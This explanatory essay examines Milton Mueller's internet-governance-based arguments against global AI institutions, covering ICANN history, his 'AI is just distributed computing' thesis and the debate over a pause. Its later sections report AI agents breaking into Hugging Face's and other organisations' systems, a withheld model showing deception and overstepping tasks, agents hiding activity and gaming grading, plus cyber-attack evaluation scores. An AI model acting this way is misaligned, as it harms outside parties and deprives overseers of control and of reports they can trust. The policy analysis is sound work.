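# Milton Mueller and other internet governance scholars on whether AI needs new global institutions

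## What did internet governance build, and what does Mueller conclude from it?

Milton Mueller is a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2004 he co-founded the Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research and advocacy group there, and he still directs it. Internet governance means the rules, standards and bodies that coordinate the internet across borders. Mueller has written four books on the subject. In 2014, according to his Georgia Tech profile, *Milton L Mueller*, he also joined the group that coordinated the end of US control over the internet's central registries.

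In his recent articles on artificial intelligence, Mueller argues that AI is a set of applications of distributed computing and that nobody should build a global regime for it, least of all one that governments run. But he would like non-state actors to form new global institutions for digital technology as a whole. Both positions owe much to the history of ICANN.

### ICANN, the IETF and the IGF

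The domain name system turns memorable names into the numerical addresses computers use to route traffic. The root zone, at the top of the system, is the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .org. If different networks relied on different root lists, the same name could lead to different places, so the system needs one authoritative list and someone to decide what goes on it. That is the main job of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a non-profit corporation in California. It also hands out blocks of numerical addresses at the highest level.

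ICANN's power comes from contracts. A company that wants to run a generic top-level domain signs an agreement with ICANN and accepts its policies. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) limit it to this work. It may not regulate the content that domain names lead to, and no government has given it regulatory authority. Governments sit on an advisory committee, whose advice the board must consider but can reject.

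The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has written the internet's technical standards since 1986. It has no members and takes no votes. Anyone can write a draft, and a working group debates it on a public mailing list until it reaches "rough consensus". More than 7,000 people take part in a year, all as individuals, even those whose employers pay them to participate. Manufacturers and network operators then choose whether to adopt the standard. The IETF says it does not in any way "control, or even patrol" the internet. Companies feel pressure to comply because equipment that departs from the common standards may not work with everyone else's.

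The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual UN meeting that grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society, which ended in Tunis in 2005. Its mandate, reproduced in the forum's *Overview of IGF*, is to discuss policy, exchange information and "where appropriate, make recommendations". It does not negotiate outcomes, according to Swiss IGF's *About the IGF*. Governments evidently still find it worth having, because they made it a permanent UN forum in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025).

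People in the field call all of this multistakeholder governance, meaning that governments, companies, engineers and civil society share in the decisions, or at least in the discussion. In an intergovernmental body such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, states decide. The UN's working definition of internet governance blurs this difference. It names governments, the private sector and civil society, each acting "in their respective roles". Mueller considers that phrase a serious concession, since the summit gave states the exclusive role of making public policy. ICANN's bylaws are similarly ambiguous, because they require policy processes "led by the private sector" but also recognise that governments are responsible for public policy.

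### What a new global institution for AI would be

Most proposals for global AI institutions resemble the ITU more than ICANN. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) sorted forty-nine of them into seven models. Some bodies would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, or help states reach political agreement. Others would coordinate national regulation, enforce standards or restrictions, respond to emergencies, run joint research, or distribute AI's benefits.

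The enforcement proposals go furthest. Sam Altman of OpenAI and colleagues suggested an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The campaign group PauseAI wanted an agency to approve training runs above a certain size before they could begin. Robert Trager and others proposed a body that would certify each country's oversight of AI, with trade barriers against countries that failed certification.

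Maas and Villalobos define an international institution as an intergovernmental organisation, a treaty body or a looser coalition of states such as the G7. ICANN is none of these, although two of the works they review present it as an example for AI. Maas and Villalobos also point out alternatives to creating new bodies. States can regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad, apply existing international law, or adapt existing organisations. They warn that supporters of new treaties often underestimate how strongly states now favour the last two options.

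Mueller objects to a global regime specific to AI, especially one controlled by states. His objection does not cover a body like ICANN with authority over part of what he calls the digital ecosystem (computing devices, networks, data and software taken together). He has spent much of his career arguing for that kind of institution.

### From Postel's list to independence

Before ICANN, a computer scientist named Jon Postel kept the internet's lists of names and numbers under contracts with the US Defense Department's research agency. This work became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Commercial use strained the arrangement. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from the US Commerce Department, lists the complaints: one company had no competition in registering names, trademark owners were fighting domain holders, and a growing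 share of users lived outside the United States but had no part in running the system.

The Clinton administration had already written, in its 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, that the private sector should lead and that governments, where they had to act, should prefer "a decentralized, contractual model of law" to regulation from above. The Commerce Department therefore asked the internet community to form a non-profit corporation. Mueller describes this as a radical break with the authority of states. The department was more cautious, writing that its policy covered only names and addresses and did not set out a system of internet "governance".

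In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, Mueller told Justin Hendrix (2025), the editor of Tech Policy Press, how ICANN tried and then abandoned board elections. Postel put together the first board "somewhat secretly, somewhat arbitrarily", and many people, including Mueller, demanded that internet users elect its directors. The Commerce Department agreed that ICANN needed a membership with some say in choosing the board. ICANN delayed the vote for three years and cut the number of elected seats. When voters picked critics, including the engineer Karl Auerbach and Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, the rest of the board kept them out of decisions and then ended elections. By 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, was calling the experiment a failure and asking governments for help, as Mueller recalled in a keynote speech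 that the Internet Governance Project (2024) published.

This disorder gave the US government a reason to keep its contract with ICANN, but other governments objected that a supposedly private, global body answered to one state. They raised the objection at the World Summit and again at an ITU conference in late 2012, where the United States opposed government control of the internet while exercising some itself. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. Mueller acknowledges that ICANN had nothing to do with that surveillance, but he thinks it was not entirely unfair for people to connect the two politically.

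Early in 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its oversight of ICANN, on condition that ICANN first made itself accountable. That April Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference on the future of internet governance, where government, business and civil society speakers queued separately and took turns speaking as equals. Mueller calls it the peak of the multistakeholder movement. In Washington, Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans argued that President Obama was surrendering the internet to Russia and China. They failed to stop the change, and on 1 October 2016 ICANN (2016) announced that the contract had expired. The process, known as the IANA transition, was completed sixteen years after the US government's original deadline.

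To become independent, ICANN had to rewrite its bylaws. The organised groups within its community can now challenge the board's decisions and, as a last resort, recall the board. Governments also belong to that community, but they cannot vote on a challenge to a decision that the board based on their collective advice.

### The lessons of the 2025 book

Mueller published this history in 2025 as *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*. In a passage that appears in Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, he writes that the story has "a moderately happy ending" because the new ICANN realised "to some degree" the idea of running the registries without states. His main evidence is that ICANN refused to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of Ukraine. He also faults ICANN for making policy slowly and responding late to Europe's data protection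 law, and says the attempted sale of the .org registry raised doubts about its accountability and about the influence of US jurisdiction, under which it has always operated.

The Internet Governance Project (2025) is less guarded in its own summary of the book. It says ICANN has succeeded in insulating the registries from geopolitics, and it presents governance by non-state actors as a "viable and preferable alternative" to state sovereignty over the digital world. The Russian case supports the first claim, since critics of US control had worried about this kind of action, the removal of a country's domains from the root. The second claim covers much more than a registry of names and numbers, and it comes from a group whose director campaigned for the outcome the group praises.

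In the book's conclusion, Mueller argues that AI now has the place in the public imagination that the internet had in the mid-1990s, and that it attracts similar fears and calls for governments to step in. He distrusts government intervention because states often turn technologies into weapons or care more about surveillance than about the public good. He would rather people explored other arrangements, such as industry self-regulation or new transnational bodies, with "a more confident vision of human-technical possibilities, as happened in 1998".

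In his keynote of the year before, Mueller gives reasons to doubt that AI governance could fully repeat what was done in 1998. He rules out handing AI to the existing internet bodies because they have no means of settling questions such as liability for AI applications, and the extra work would probably ruin what they do well. A new body would need some source of leverage, and ICANN had an unusually good one in the domain name root. Every network operator is better off using the same root as all the others, so nobody gains by defecting alone (a Nash equilibrium). Domain names were also a new resource over which only the American government had authority. Mueller sees "no centralized root zone" in AI, and he calls the idea of a common institutional home laughable because the interests involved are so far apart, especially where national security is concerned.

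Others do see leverage in AI, chiefly in the advanced chips that developers need, and Maas and Villalobos's review includes a proposal for an international chip registry. But such a registry would have to restrain people who would often gain by evading it, whereas the domain name system rewards those who stay in it. If Mueller is right about this difference, ICANN's history gives AI policymakers some reason for confidence in new institutions but very little guidance on how to build one.

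### Mueller against the word "multistakeholder"

In the keynote Mueller, a veteran of ICANN, called "multistakeholder" an empty label and proposed dropping it rather than recommending the multistakeholder model for AI. The founders of the IETF, the regional address registries and ICANN never used the word, he said; they talked about "privatization". IETF participants represented only themselves. The internet community adopted "multistakeholder" between 2002 and 2005, during the World Summit, because it appealed to governments and to the organisations around the UN. He thinks the term was useful for a decade because it weakened states' claim to a monopoly, but that it also obscured the fact that people other than states held authority in these institutions, which was new.

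Mueller's history of the word "multistakeholder" is slightly too simple. The Commerce Department's 1998 statement refers to internet users abroad as "stakeholders", and it describes a plan for the domain name system, from 1996 and 1997, that would have given specified stakeholder groups seats on an oversight committee. The idea of representing interests by group therefore predates the UN summit that supplied the longer word. His complaint about substance still holds, because any organisation can invite a wide range of people and call itself multistakeholder without saying who decides, or how.

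He was just as critical of the practice when he spoke to Hendrix a year later. He said advocates had been naive to think that more participants would make everything better, because participation takes money and time, and those who can afford it are specialists and businesses with something to earn. ICANN had used participation as a substitute for accountability. While it was avoiding elections, it offered the public many working groups, comment periods and advisory committees.

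Mueller envisions looser arrangements than any of these bodies. His example in the keynote is the policing of online content, where platforms, fact-checkers and volunteer groups already work in overlapping networks that depend mostly on reputation and cooperation. He would keep state power for tasks like prosecuting violent criminals and disabling ransomware gangs. It is unclear whether such networks could ever impose a rule on an unwilling company or army, and in the interview he did not claim to have solved that problem. He said that a better balance between markets and regulation will not come from the nation-state, and that it does not seem possible through an agreement among nation-states. Private multistakeholder institutions, he said, do not seem able to impose hard regulation either. "So I don't know where that's going," he told Hendrix, adding that this was exactly what the IGP was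 working on.

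## Why does Mueller say that AI is just distributed computing?

Mueller's doubts about how anyone could govern AI start with the question of what AI is. When Hendrix asked him to describe his field, he called it the policy of the digital ecosystem. He had started out in telecommunications policy, which became internet policy as the internet took over telecommunications. He sees AI as another outgrowth of the same system. He argues this in a 2024 conference paper, *Rethinking AI Governance*, and in *It's Just Distributed Computing*, a 2025 article in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*.

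Distributed computing means that many separate machines, joined by a network, share the work of storing and processing information. Machine learning means software that works out its rules from examples, where an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Mueller's argument connects the two in five steps:

1. "Artificial intelligence" is a label for many different applications of machine learning. It is not a single technology.
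2. All these applications depend on the worldwide digital ecosystem and its four components: devices, networks, data and software.
3. Machine learning caused the same policy problems on the early internet that people now blame on AI.
4. Anyone who wants to govern AI capability as such must therefore control all four components, which amounts to controlling distributed computing.
5. It is better to regulate particular applications.

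In the 2024 paper, Mueller rejects "AI" altogether as a name for something to govern. He admits that denying AI's existence may sound "tendentious and exaggerated", but he thinks it makes a more accurate account possible. He writes that scientists already knew in the 1940s that computers had the potential for automatic control and machine learning. Progress since then has depended on improvements in all four components. The large language models behind today's chatbots needed fast processors, fast connections and the enormous amount of text that people had put online.

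The framework can also be used to assess any proposal by asking which components it would have to control. In the journal article, Mueller applies it to five recent proposals. In the 2024 paper, he argues that "AI governance" presupposes comprehensive rules for data, controls on making and selling semiconductors, effective internet governance, and regulation of cloud providers, platforms and software. He expects such controls to considerably reduce free expression, competition and room to experiment. He also doubts that anyone could impose them, because states compete for power and no state has authority over the whole system.

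Mueller concludes that "AI governance is just digital governance," so his objection to a global regime for AI does not extend to bodies like ICANN.

### A training limit and a medical rule

To illustrate the checklist with an invented example that is not Mueller's, suppose governments agreed to ban training any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, developers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then multiplying the result by about six. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, or 9 × 10²⁵, just under the limit.

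The governments would have to start with devices. Chipmakers would report who bought their most advanced products, and data centres would let inspectors see what the chips were doing.

The rules would next have to cover networks, because a developer in one country can rent chips in another. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was working with a cloud company in Malaysia on a project with about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would reach the limit in about 32 days. Every country with large data centres would therefore have to make cloud companies identify their customers and report large computing jobs.

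Software is harder to control. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a model as capable as one the limit rules out this year may be legal next year. The governments could keep lowering the limit or try to stop people publishing better methods. Regulators could ignore data at first, since the limit counts only operations. They would have to police it too if they wanted to stop developers from training small models on the answers of larger ones, which recovers some of the larger models' ability with little computation.

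How much of the ecosystem the governments must control therefore depends on their goal. They might need to control only the chips and the data centres to slow down the few largest projects, but they would have to control most of the items on Mueller's list to permanently limit what AI can do anywhere.

Now suppose a medical regulator made a rule for software that looks for tumours in scans. The maker would have to show that the software is accurate for the patients who will depend on it, report errors, and apply again after a major change. The regulator would examine the data and software behind this one product. It would not need to know who owned the world's chips. It already has inspectors and legal powers, and courts have ways of deciding who is responsible for a missed diagnosis. This is application-specific regulation, and Mueller says it allows "a more decentralized, freer and more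 effective method" of settling conflicts over policy.

The comparison somewhat favours Mueller, because the two rules have different purposes. Supporters of a training limit worry about a model that could do serious harm in many fields, including some that nobody has thought of. A medical regulator could do its job perfectly without addressing that worry.

### Old problems at new prices

Mueller's historical claim is well supported. Search engines and social media feeds relied on machine learning long before ChatGPT, and people were already arguing about how these services affected privacy, fairness and public debate. In the journal article, Mueller presents three short case studies of large-scale machine learning since the rise of the internet. A legislature that treats a biased hiring program as unprecedented may well overlook its existing employment law.

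However, Mueller's claim in the 2024 paper that *every* problem attributed to AI arose earlier is so broad that it is hard to defend. A technology can develop continuously and still abruptly change what people can afford to do with it.

Software vulnerabilities are a good test of Mueller's claim because they are as old as software. The Internet Governance Project's *AI, Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) discusses Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from general release. Anthropic ran the model a thousand times over the code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. Companies have long paid outside researchers a bounty for each serious bug they report. Those bounties reflected how few people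 could find such bugs, and the IGP expects them to fall as the work becomes cheaper.

The post, which includes the prompts that its author apparently gave to a language model, then discusses where the difficulty has moved. AI can also write repairs. Team Atlanta, a group that had won a US government competition in automated security, tested ten AI configurations on 63 real software crashes. The best produced correct repairs about 71% of the time. But around a fifth of even that configuration's repairs passed every automatic check and were still wrong, for instance because they hid a symptom without fixing the cause. The researchers had to read all 630 repairs. The IGP concludes that the scarce resource is now people who know a program well enough to judge a repair.

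The IGP interprets Anthropic's Project Glasswing in the same way. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to twelve partner organisations, including Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty others that maintain critical software. The IGP calls this club a "transitional institution". It makes sense while few people have the capability, but will dissolve once many do, unless it finds other ways to be useful. The IGP also notes that Anthropic now finds the flaws, coordinates their disclosure and decides who may use the model, jobs that independent parties used to divide. At the time of the post, fewer than 1% of the flaws had a fix. Outsiders have since had trouble judging the results because Anthropic withholds details until users have had time to install the fixes, as its *Glasswing initial update* explains.

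The post applies Mueller's method well by examining one field, its existing institutions, and what has changed for them. But the IGP also calls the change a "capability discontinuity" and accepts that its urgency justified action outside the normal market. That is hard to reconcile with the view that recent AI brings no governance problems of its own. Glasswing suits Mueller's preference for non-state arrangements, since Anthropic acted privately and voluntarily. But it restricts access to the model itself, whatever the user wants it for, instead of regulating a particular application.

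### Does controlling AI mean controlling everything?

Mueller's fourth step has a logical gap. If AI needs devices, networks, data and software, a government can stop a project by withholding any one of them. It would have to control all four only if developers could make up for a shortage of one with more of another.

Advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold. Computing in general may be everywhere, but the computing needed to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, is not very distributed. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips and large proprietary datasets, and the R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* observes that a handful of firms increasingly control both. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, likewise finds that a small number of companies hold much of the computing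 power, capital and expertise.

The IGP's writing on export controls in effect answers this question. *Running a Race Looking Backwards* describes how China has responded to American limits on the sale of advanced chips. Chinese manufacturers bought more of their chipmaking equipment from domestic suppliers, whose share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, and from Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore. Companies rented computing power in Southeast Asia, and developers such as DeepSeek designed models that need less of it. The government linked data centres in the crowded east to cheap energy in the west. Members of Congress have reacted with bills to extend the controls, including RASA, which would cover remote access to chips through the cloud, and the MATCH Act, which would cover goods used to make semiconductors.

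Mueller's framework would predict this kind of spread, in which each restriction creates a reason for the next, but it is still far from total control of computing. All five bills that the IGP lists deal with chips, the equipment to make them or access to them, and none would regulate training data or the design of models. The IGP also concedes that China still faces some bottlenecks and that the debate is now about how long the controls can delay it. Many supporters of the controls would be content with a delay. The IGP replies that a lead of six or nine months would hardly decide a war, which disputes the value of a delay but not governments' ability to cause one.

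It cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls have cut the market value of the affected American companies by $158 billion and that of the Chinese targets by only $18 billion. These shareholder losses are a poor measure of how much computing power China went without. In a later post, "The Hit Job on Jensen Huang", the Internet Governance Project reported that experts were increasingly sceptical that the controls work.

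The Internet Governance Project's *Thank the China Hawks for Higher Prices of Digital Devices* (2026) looks at the cost to everyone else. The price of the ordinary memory in phones and laptops has risen about 700% since 2022. Memory makers have been moving production to the high-bandwidth memory that AI needs, which took 2% of their silicon wafers in 2023 and is expected to take 20% by the end of 2026. The IGP accepts that AI demand explains part of the shortage but blames Washington more. The Pentagon has listed CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, as a military company. American firms may legally buy from it but avoid doing so because they fear harsher restrictions later.

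According to the IGP, the shortage "would collapse almost overnight" if Apple could sign a large contract with CXMT without that risk, but it doesn't say how much memory CXMT could supply. The listing also concerns CXMT's alleged military ties, so it is weak evidence about what governing AI would require. The post does illustrate Mueller's point that restrictions on a shared component hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. But the IGP also reports that three companies collect about 90% of the revenue from this type of memory, which makes the industry fairly easy for governments to regulate.

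In June 2026 the US Commerce Department tried a narrower measure than chip controls when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it disabled both models, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. The department withdrew the order less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile.

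So the government took away a capability with a single directive to a single company, without needing to control the world's data or networks. The directive was also very blunt. In *On Fable and Export Controls*, the security group AI Village complained that it deprived defenders, including American users, of their tools. A more precise order would have required Anthropic to verify every user's identity, which begins to look like the wider control that Mueller fears. Such orders also work only while a company keeps the model on computers it controls. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, describes as open-weight. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, and no government can recall the copies.

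### One model with many uses

Regulation by application assumes that somebody is responsible for each application. A frontier model makes this harder because one system can serve many fields. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* lists uses in scientific research, software development, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning, possibly for millions of users. A medical regulator can examine a diagnostic product built on such a model, but it has no reason to ask whether the same model could break into a hospital's network, and a criminal would not seek approval for that use.

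Cyberattack is also where the evidence has changed fastest. In its April post, the IGP cited a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that Mythos Preview could carry out attacks in several stages. It had done so only on small, weakly defended systems, and nobody knew how it would do against better-defended ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

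OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra did better still. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

Another of Irregular's tests, CyScenarioBench, measures whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, including planning, adapting and recovering when a step fails. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 22 narrower tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once.

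The newer model was stronger on all three sets of tests, which ranged from single flaws to whole attacks. But these scores still don't show how a model would do against a hardened network with people actively defending it, a question that was open in April.

Mueller can reply that the remedy is still better security rather than a regulator for AI. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports similar advice from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. They recommend stronger security practices, better software, faster responses and more sharing of information about threats. Organisations could do all of this without settling what AI is. Mueller would also still rely on states to disable ransomware gangs.

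Tech Policy Press' *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age* also supports Mueller, warning that governments will probably use real AI security risks to justify more control over infrastructure and data.

Better defences may come too slowly, though. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, suggests that the costs may favour attackers. It also says the medium-term risk is likely to depend partly on who has access to the most advanced tools. That access concerns the model itself, and the question of who gets it comes up before anyone has chosen an application.

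The UK institute's work suggests a kind of oversight that falls between Mueller's two options. Its staff measured a model's general capabilities, which required access to the model and a simulated network, not control of the world's computers. A government could require such a test before release. This would govern AI capability as such, but it would apply to a few companies and leave most of the digital ecosystem alone. It would not reach developers in countries without the same rule.

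## Does Mueller's case against a global pause or safety body hold?

Mueller argues that a global body for AI safety is unnecessary, because predictions of the catastrophe it would prevent rest on mistaken ideas about machines, and that it would not work, because rival states would neither trust nor obey it. Either claim could be right without the other. Both concern bodies specifically for AI, not the wider digital institutions he would like to see.

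### The argument that AGI is a myth

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Some people who expect AGI fear that it would escape human control and wipe out humanity. Mueller disputed this fear in a May 2024 paper for the Internet Governance Project, which grew into a December 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He argues that the fear rests on three fallacies.

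He calls one of them limitless generality, the idea that a machine could have an all-purpose intelligence like a person's and apply it to anything. He objects partly because, he says, machines need a clear measure of success to teach themselves. A chess program, for example, can improve by playing itself millions of times because the rules always determine who won. No comparable rules determine whether a program has run a city well, so self-play can't extend its ability from chess to everything else. The same difficulty applies to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, since a system that redesigns itself needs some way to tell whether the new version is better.

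Mueller argues that attributing human-like goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation to machines is a mistake, which he calls anthropomorphism. Programs do sometimes optimize for things their designers never wanted, which researchers call misalignment. Mueller compares this with loopholes in laws and contracts. A taxpayer can obey every word of a tax law and still defeat its purpose, and the legislature then amends the law. If misalignment is like that, people can find the faults and correct them as they go.

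The remaining fallacy is omnipotence, the idea that superior powers of calculation would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. Mueller thinks this is unrealistic.

The extinction scenario depends on all three ideas, so Mueller can defeat it by refuting any one of them. The case for a safety body rests on weaker assumptions. A system that is competent in several fields, pursues the wrong objective and can break into other people's computers might do enough damage to justify oversight, even if it has no desires and is far from omnipotent.

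### The three premises after 2026

Two mathematical results from 2026 bear on how general AI is. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Both results are impressive, but mathematics has an unusually clear measure of success, because proof-checking software either accepts a proof or rejects it. The results are therefore compatible with what Mueller says about self-teaching, though they show how far a machine can get with such a measure.

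METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has evidence that is harder for Mueller to explain. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it found that public models could complete tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. METR tests mostly software work, so this doesn't prove general intelligence. But if progress depended on a clear measure in each task, the hard-to-score tasks should have lagged far behind. Either skills carry over from one kind of task to another, or developers have found rougher measures that are good enough for training.

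Mueller's premise also does little to rule out recursive self-improvement. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments that produce numbers, and a machine can practise that kind of work. The Irish Times (2026) reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic says that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

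The record is mixed on whether people correct misaligned systems. In September OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This partly supports Mueller, because a company found a fault and held the product back without needing a global agency to tell it to. But OpenAI also set the standard, ran the test and judged the result, and nothing obliges a less careful competitor to do the same.

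OpenAI had been less successful earlier that summer, when AI agents it was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In this case the testing itself harmed an outside company. Agents belonging to Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

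The UN's new scientific panel on AI examined the Hugging Face breach in September. According to the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

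If an agent hid its activity, the comparison with loopholes would still describe the fault correctly, but it would be less reassuring for Mueller. A legislature can amend a tax law because it notices the missing revenue, and it usually has years to do so. With a hidden activity, nobody would know that there was anything to amend.

Some critics of the panel interpret the breach more as Mueller might. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, say the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had already complained that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. They have a point about who should pay, but a company can be negligent and its agent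 misaligned at the same time.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *Sock puppets* (2026), Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A model can do this without human-like desires, so the charge of anthropomorphism does not apply. This also complicates Mueller's point about measures of success, because a machine that needs a measure to learn from may learn to satisfy the measure rather than to help people.

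But Christiano's forecast is an expert's judgement, and it doesn't show how a model that games its grading would come to control governments and armies. The evidence from 2026 weakens Mueller's objection to omnipotence less than his other objections. The cyber evaluations showed that models have become much better at attacking computer systems, but that is still far from unlimited power over institutions.

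Mueller argues reasonably that extinction is not inevitable, but his case against the need for any oversight of general models is weak. This does not settle whether that oversight must be global. The panel gives one reason to think it must, which is that a local failure could spread across borders, and the agents that reached Hugging Face had already crossed from one organisation into another.

### Why rivals might break a pause

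Mueller's second claim doesn't depend on AGI being a myth. He could fully accept Christiano's warning and still say that a pause would fail.

Mueller made this argument in *Telecommunications Policy*, in a passage that the Internet Governance Project reprinted in June 2026. He argues that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and some do not want to pause. The United States, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India would not trust one another enough to stop, and they would not open their advanced hardware and software to foreign inspectors. Because leadership in AI promises military and commercial advantages, each would gain by continuing while the others stopped. Even if inspectors reliably caught a violator, the others could not force a large power to comply. Mueller adds that an effective pause would require systematic surveillance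 and control of computing worldwide, because he sees AI as inseparable from the rest of the digital ecosystem.

This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what suits it and all may end up worse off. The argument is strong, but it begins with an exaggeration of how many governments a pause would need. Few firms can train the most advanced models, so a pause would need only the governments with jurisdiction over those firms and their suppliers. More governments would be needed as training became cheaper, so a two-year pause would be much easier to maintain than a twenty-year one.

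### Anthropic's proposal and the IGP's reply

Anthropic revived the idea of a pause on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It warns that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In the passages that the IGP quotes, Anthropic argues that without some global means of coordination, companies and governments will have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure. It therefore says it would be "good for the world to have the option to slow or ...", so that society and alignment research can catch up.

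Anthropic asked for the option to pause but did not offer to stop. According to Fortune (2026), its condition was that several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, agree to stop on the same terms. It promised that its research institute would help build the systems a credible pause would require.

The IGP replied that Anthropic had recognised the collective-action problem and answered it with a research programme. It accepted that work on verification might be useful. But the IGP had once campaigned for a neutral international organisation to establish who was behind cyberattacks, and it had learned that "knowing what needs to be done is not the obstacle". The hard part was getting rival states to commit. The IGP thinks states are unlikely to create an institution that requires them to share data and perhaps give up a competitive advantage.

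The comparison is useful but imperfect. A state that joins an attribution body risks public blame for its own attacks in return for some help in identifying other people's. Joining a pause gets a state its rivals' restraint, which may be worth much more to it. But both arrangements require governments to let outsiders look at things they would rather keep secret, and the IGP's experience is relevant to that problem.

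In its reply, the IGP also argued that by describing AI as so dangerous, Anthropic encourages Washington to treat it as a weapon against China. Two days before Anthropic's post, President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to develop a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Although the scheme was voluntary and an earlier version would have allowed 90 days, the IGP was uneasy about a national security apparatus reviewing information technology in advance. It recalled that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians, partly to protect its own surveillance.

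This worry is more than theoretical, because an order in the same month cut foreign nationals off from two of Anthropic's models. But it is a reason to be careful about which part of a government oversees AI, and national security agencies were already taking an interest in AI without a pause. An international agreement might even restrain them. The IGP has better grounds for saying that alarm about AI strengthens the state than that a pause would.

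### Could verification change the incentives?

The best answer to Mueller is that inspectors can keep cheaters from gaining an advantage without punishing anyone, as long as they tell the other side in time to respond.

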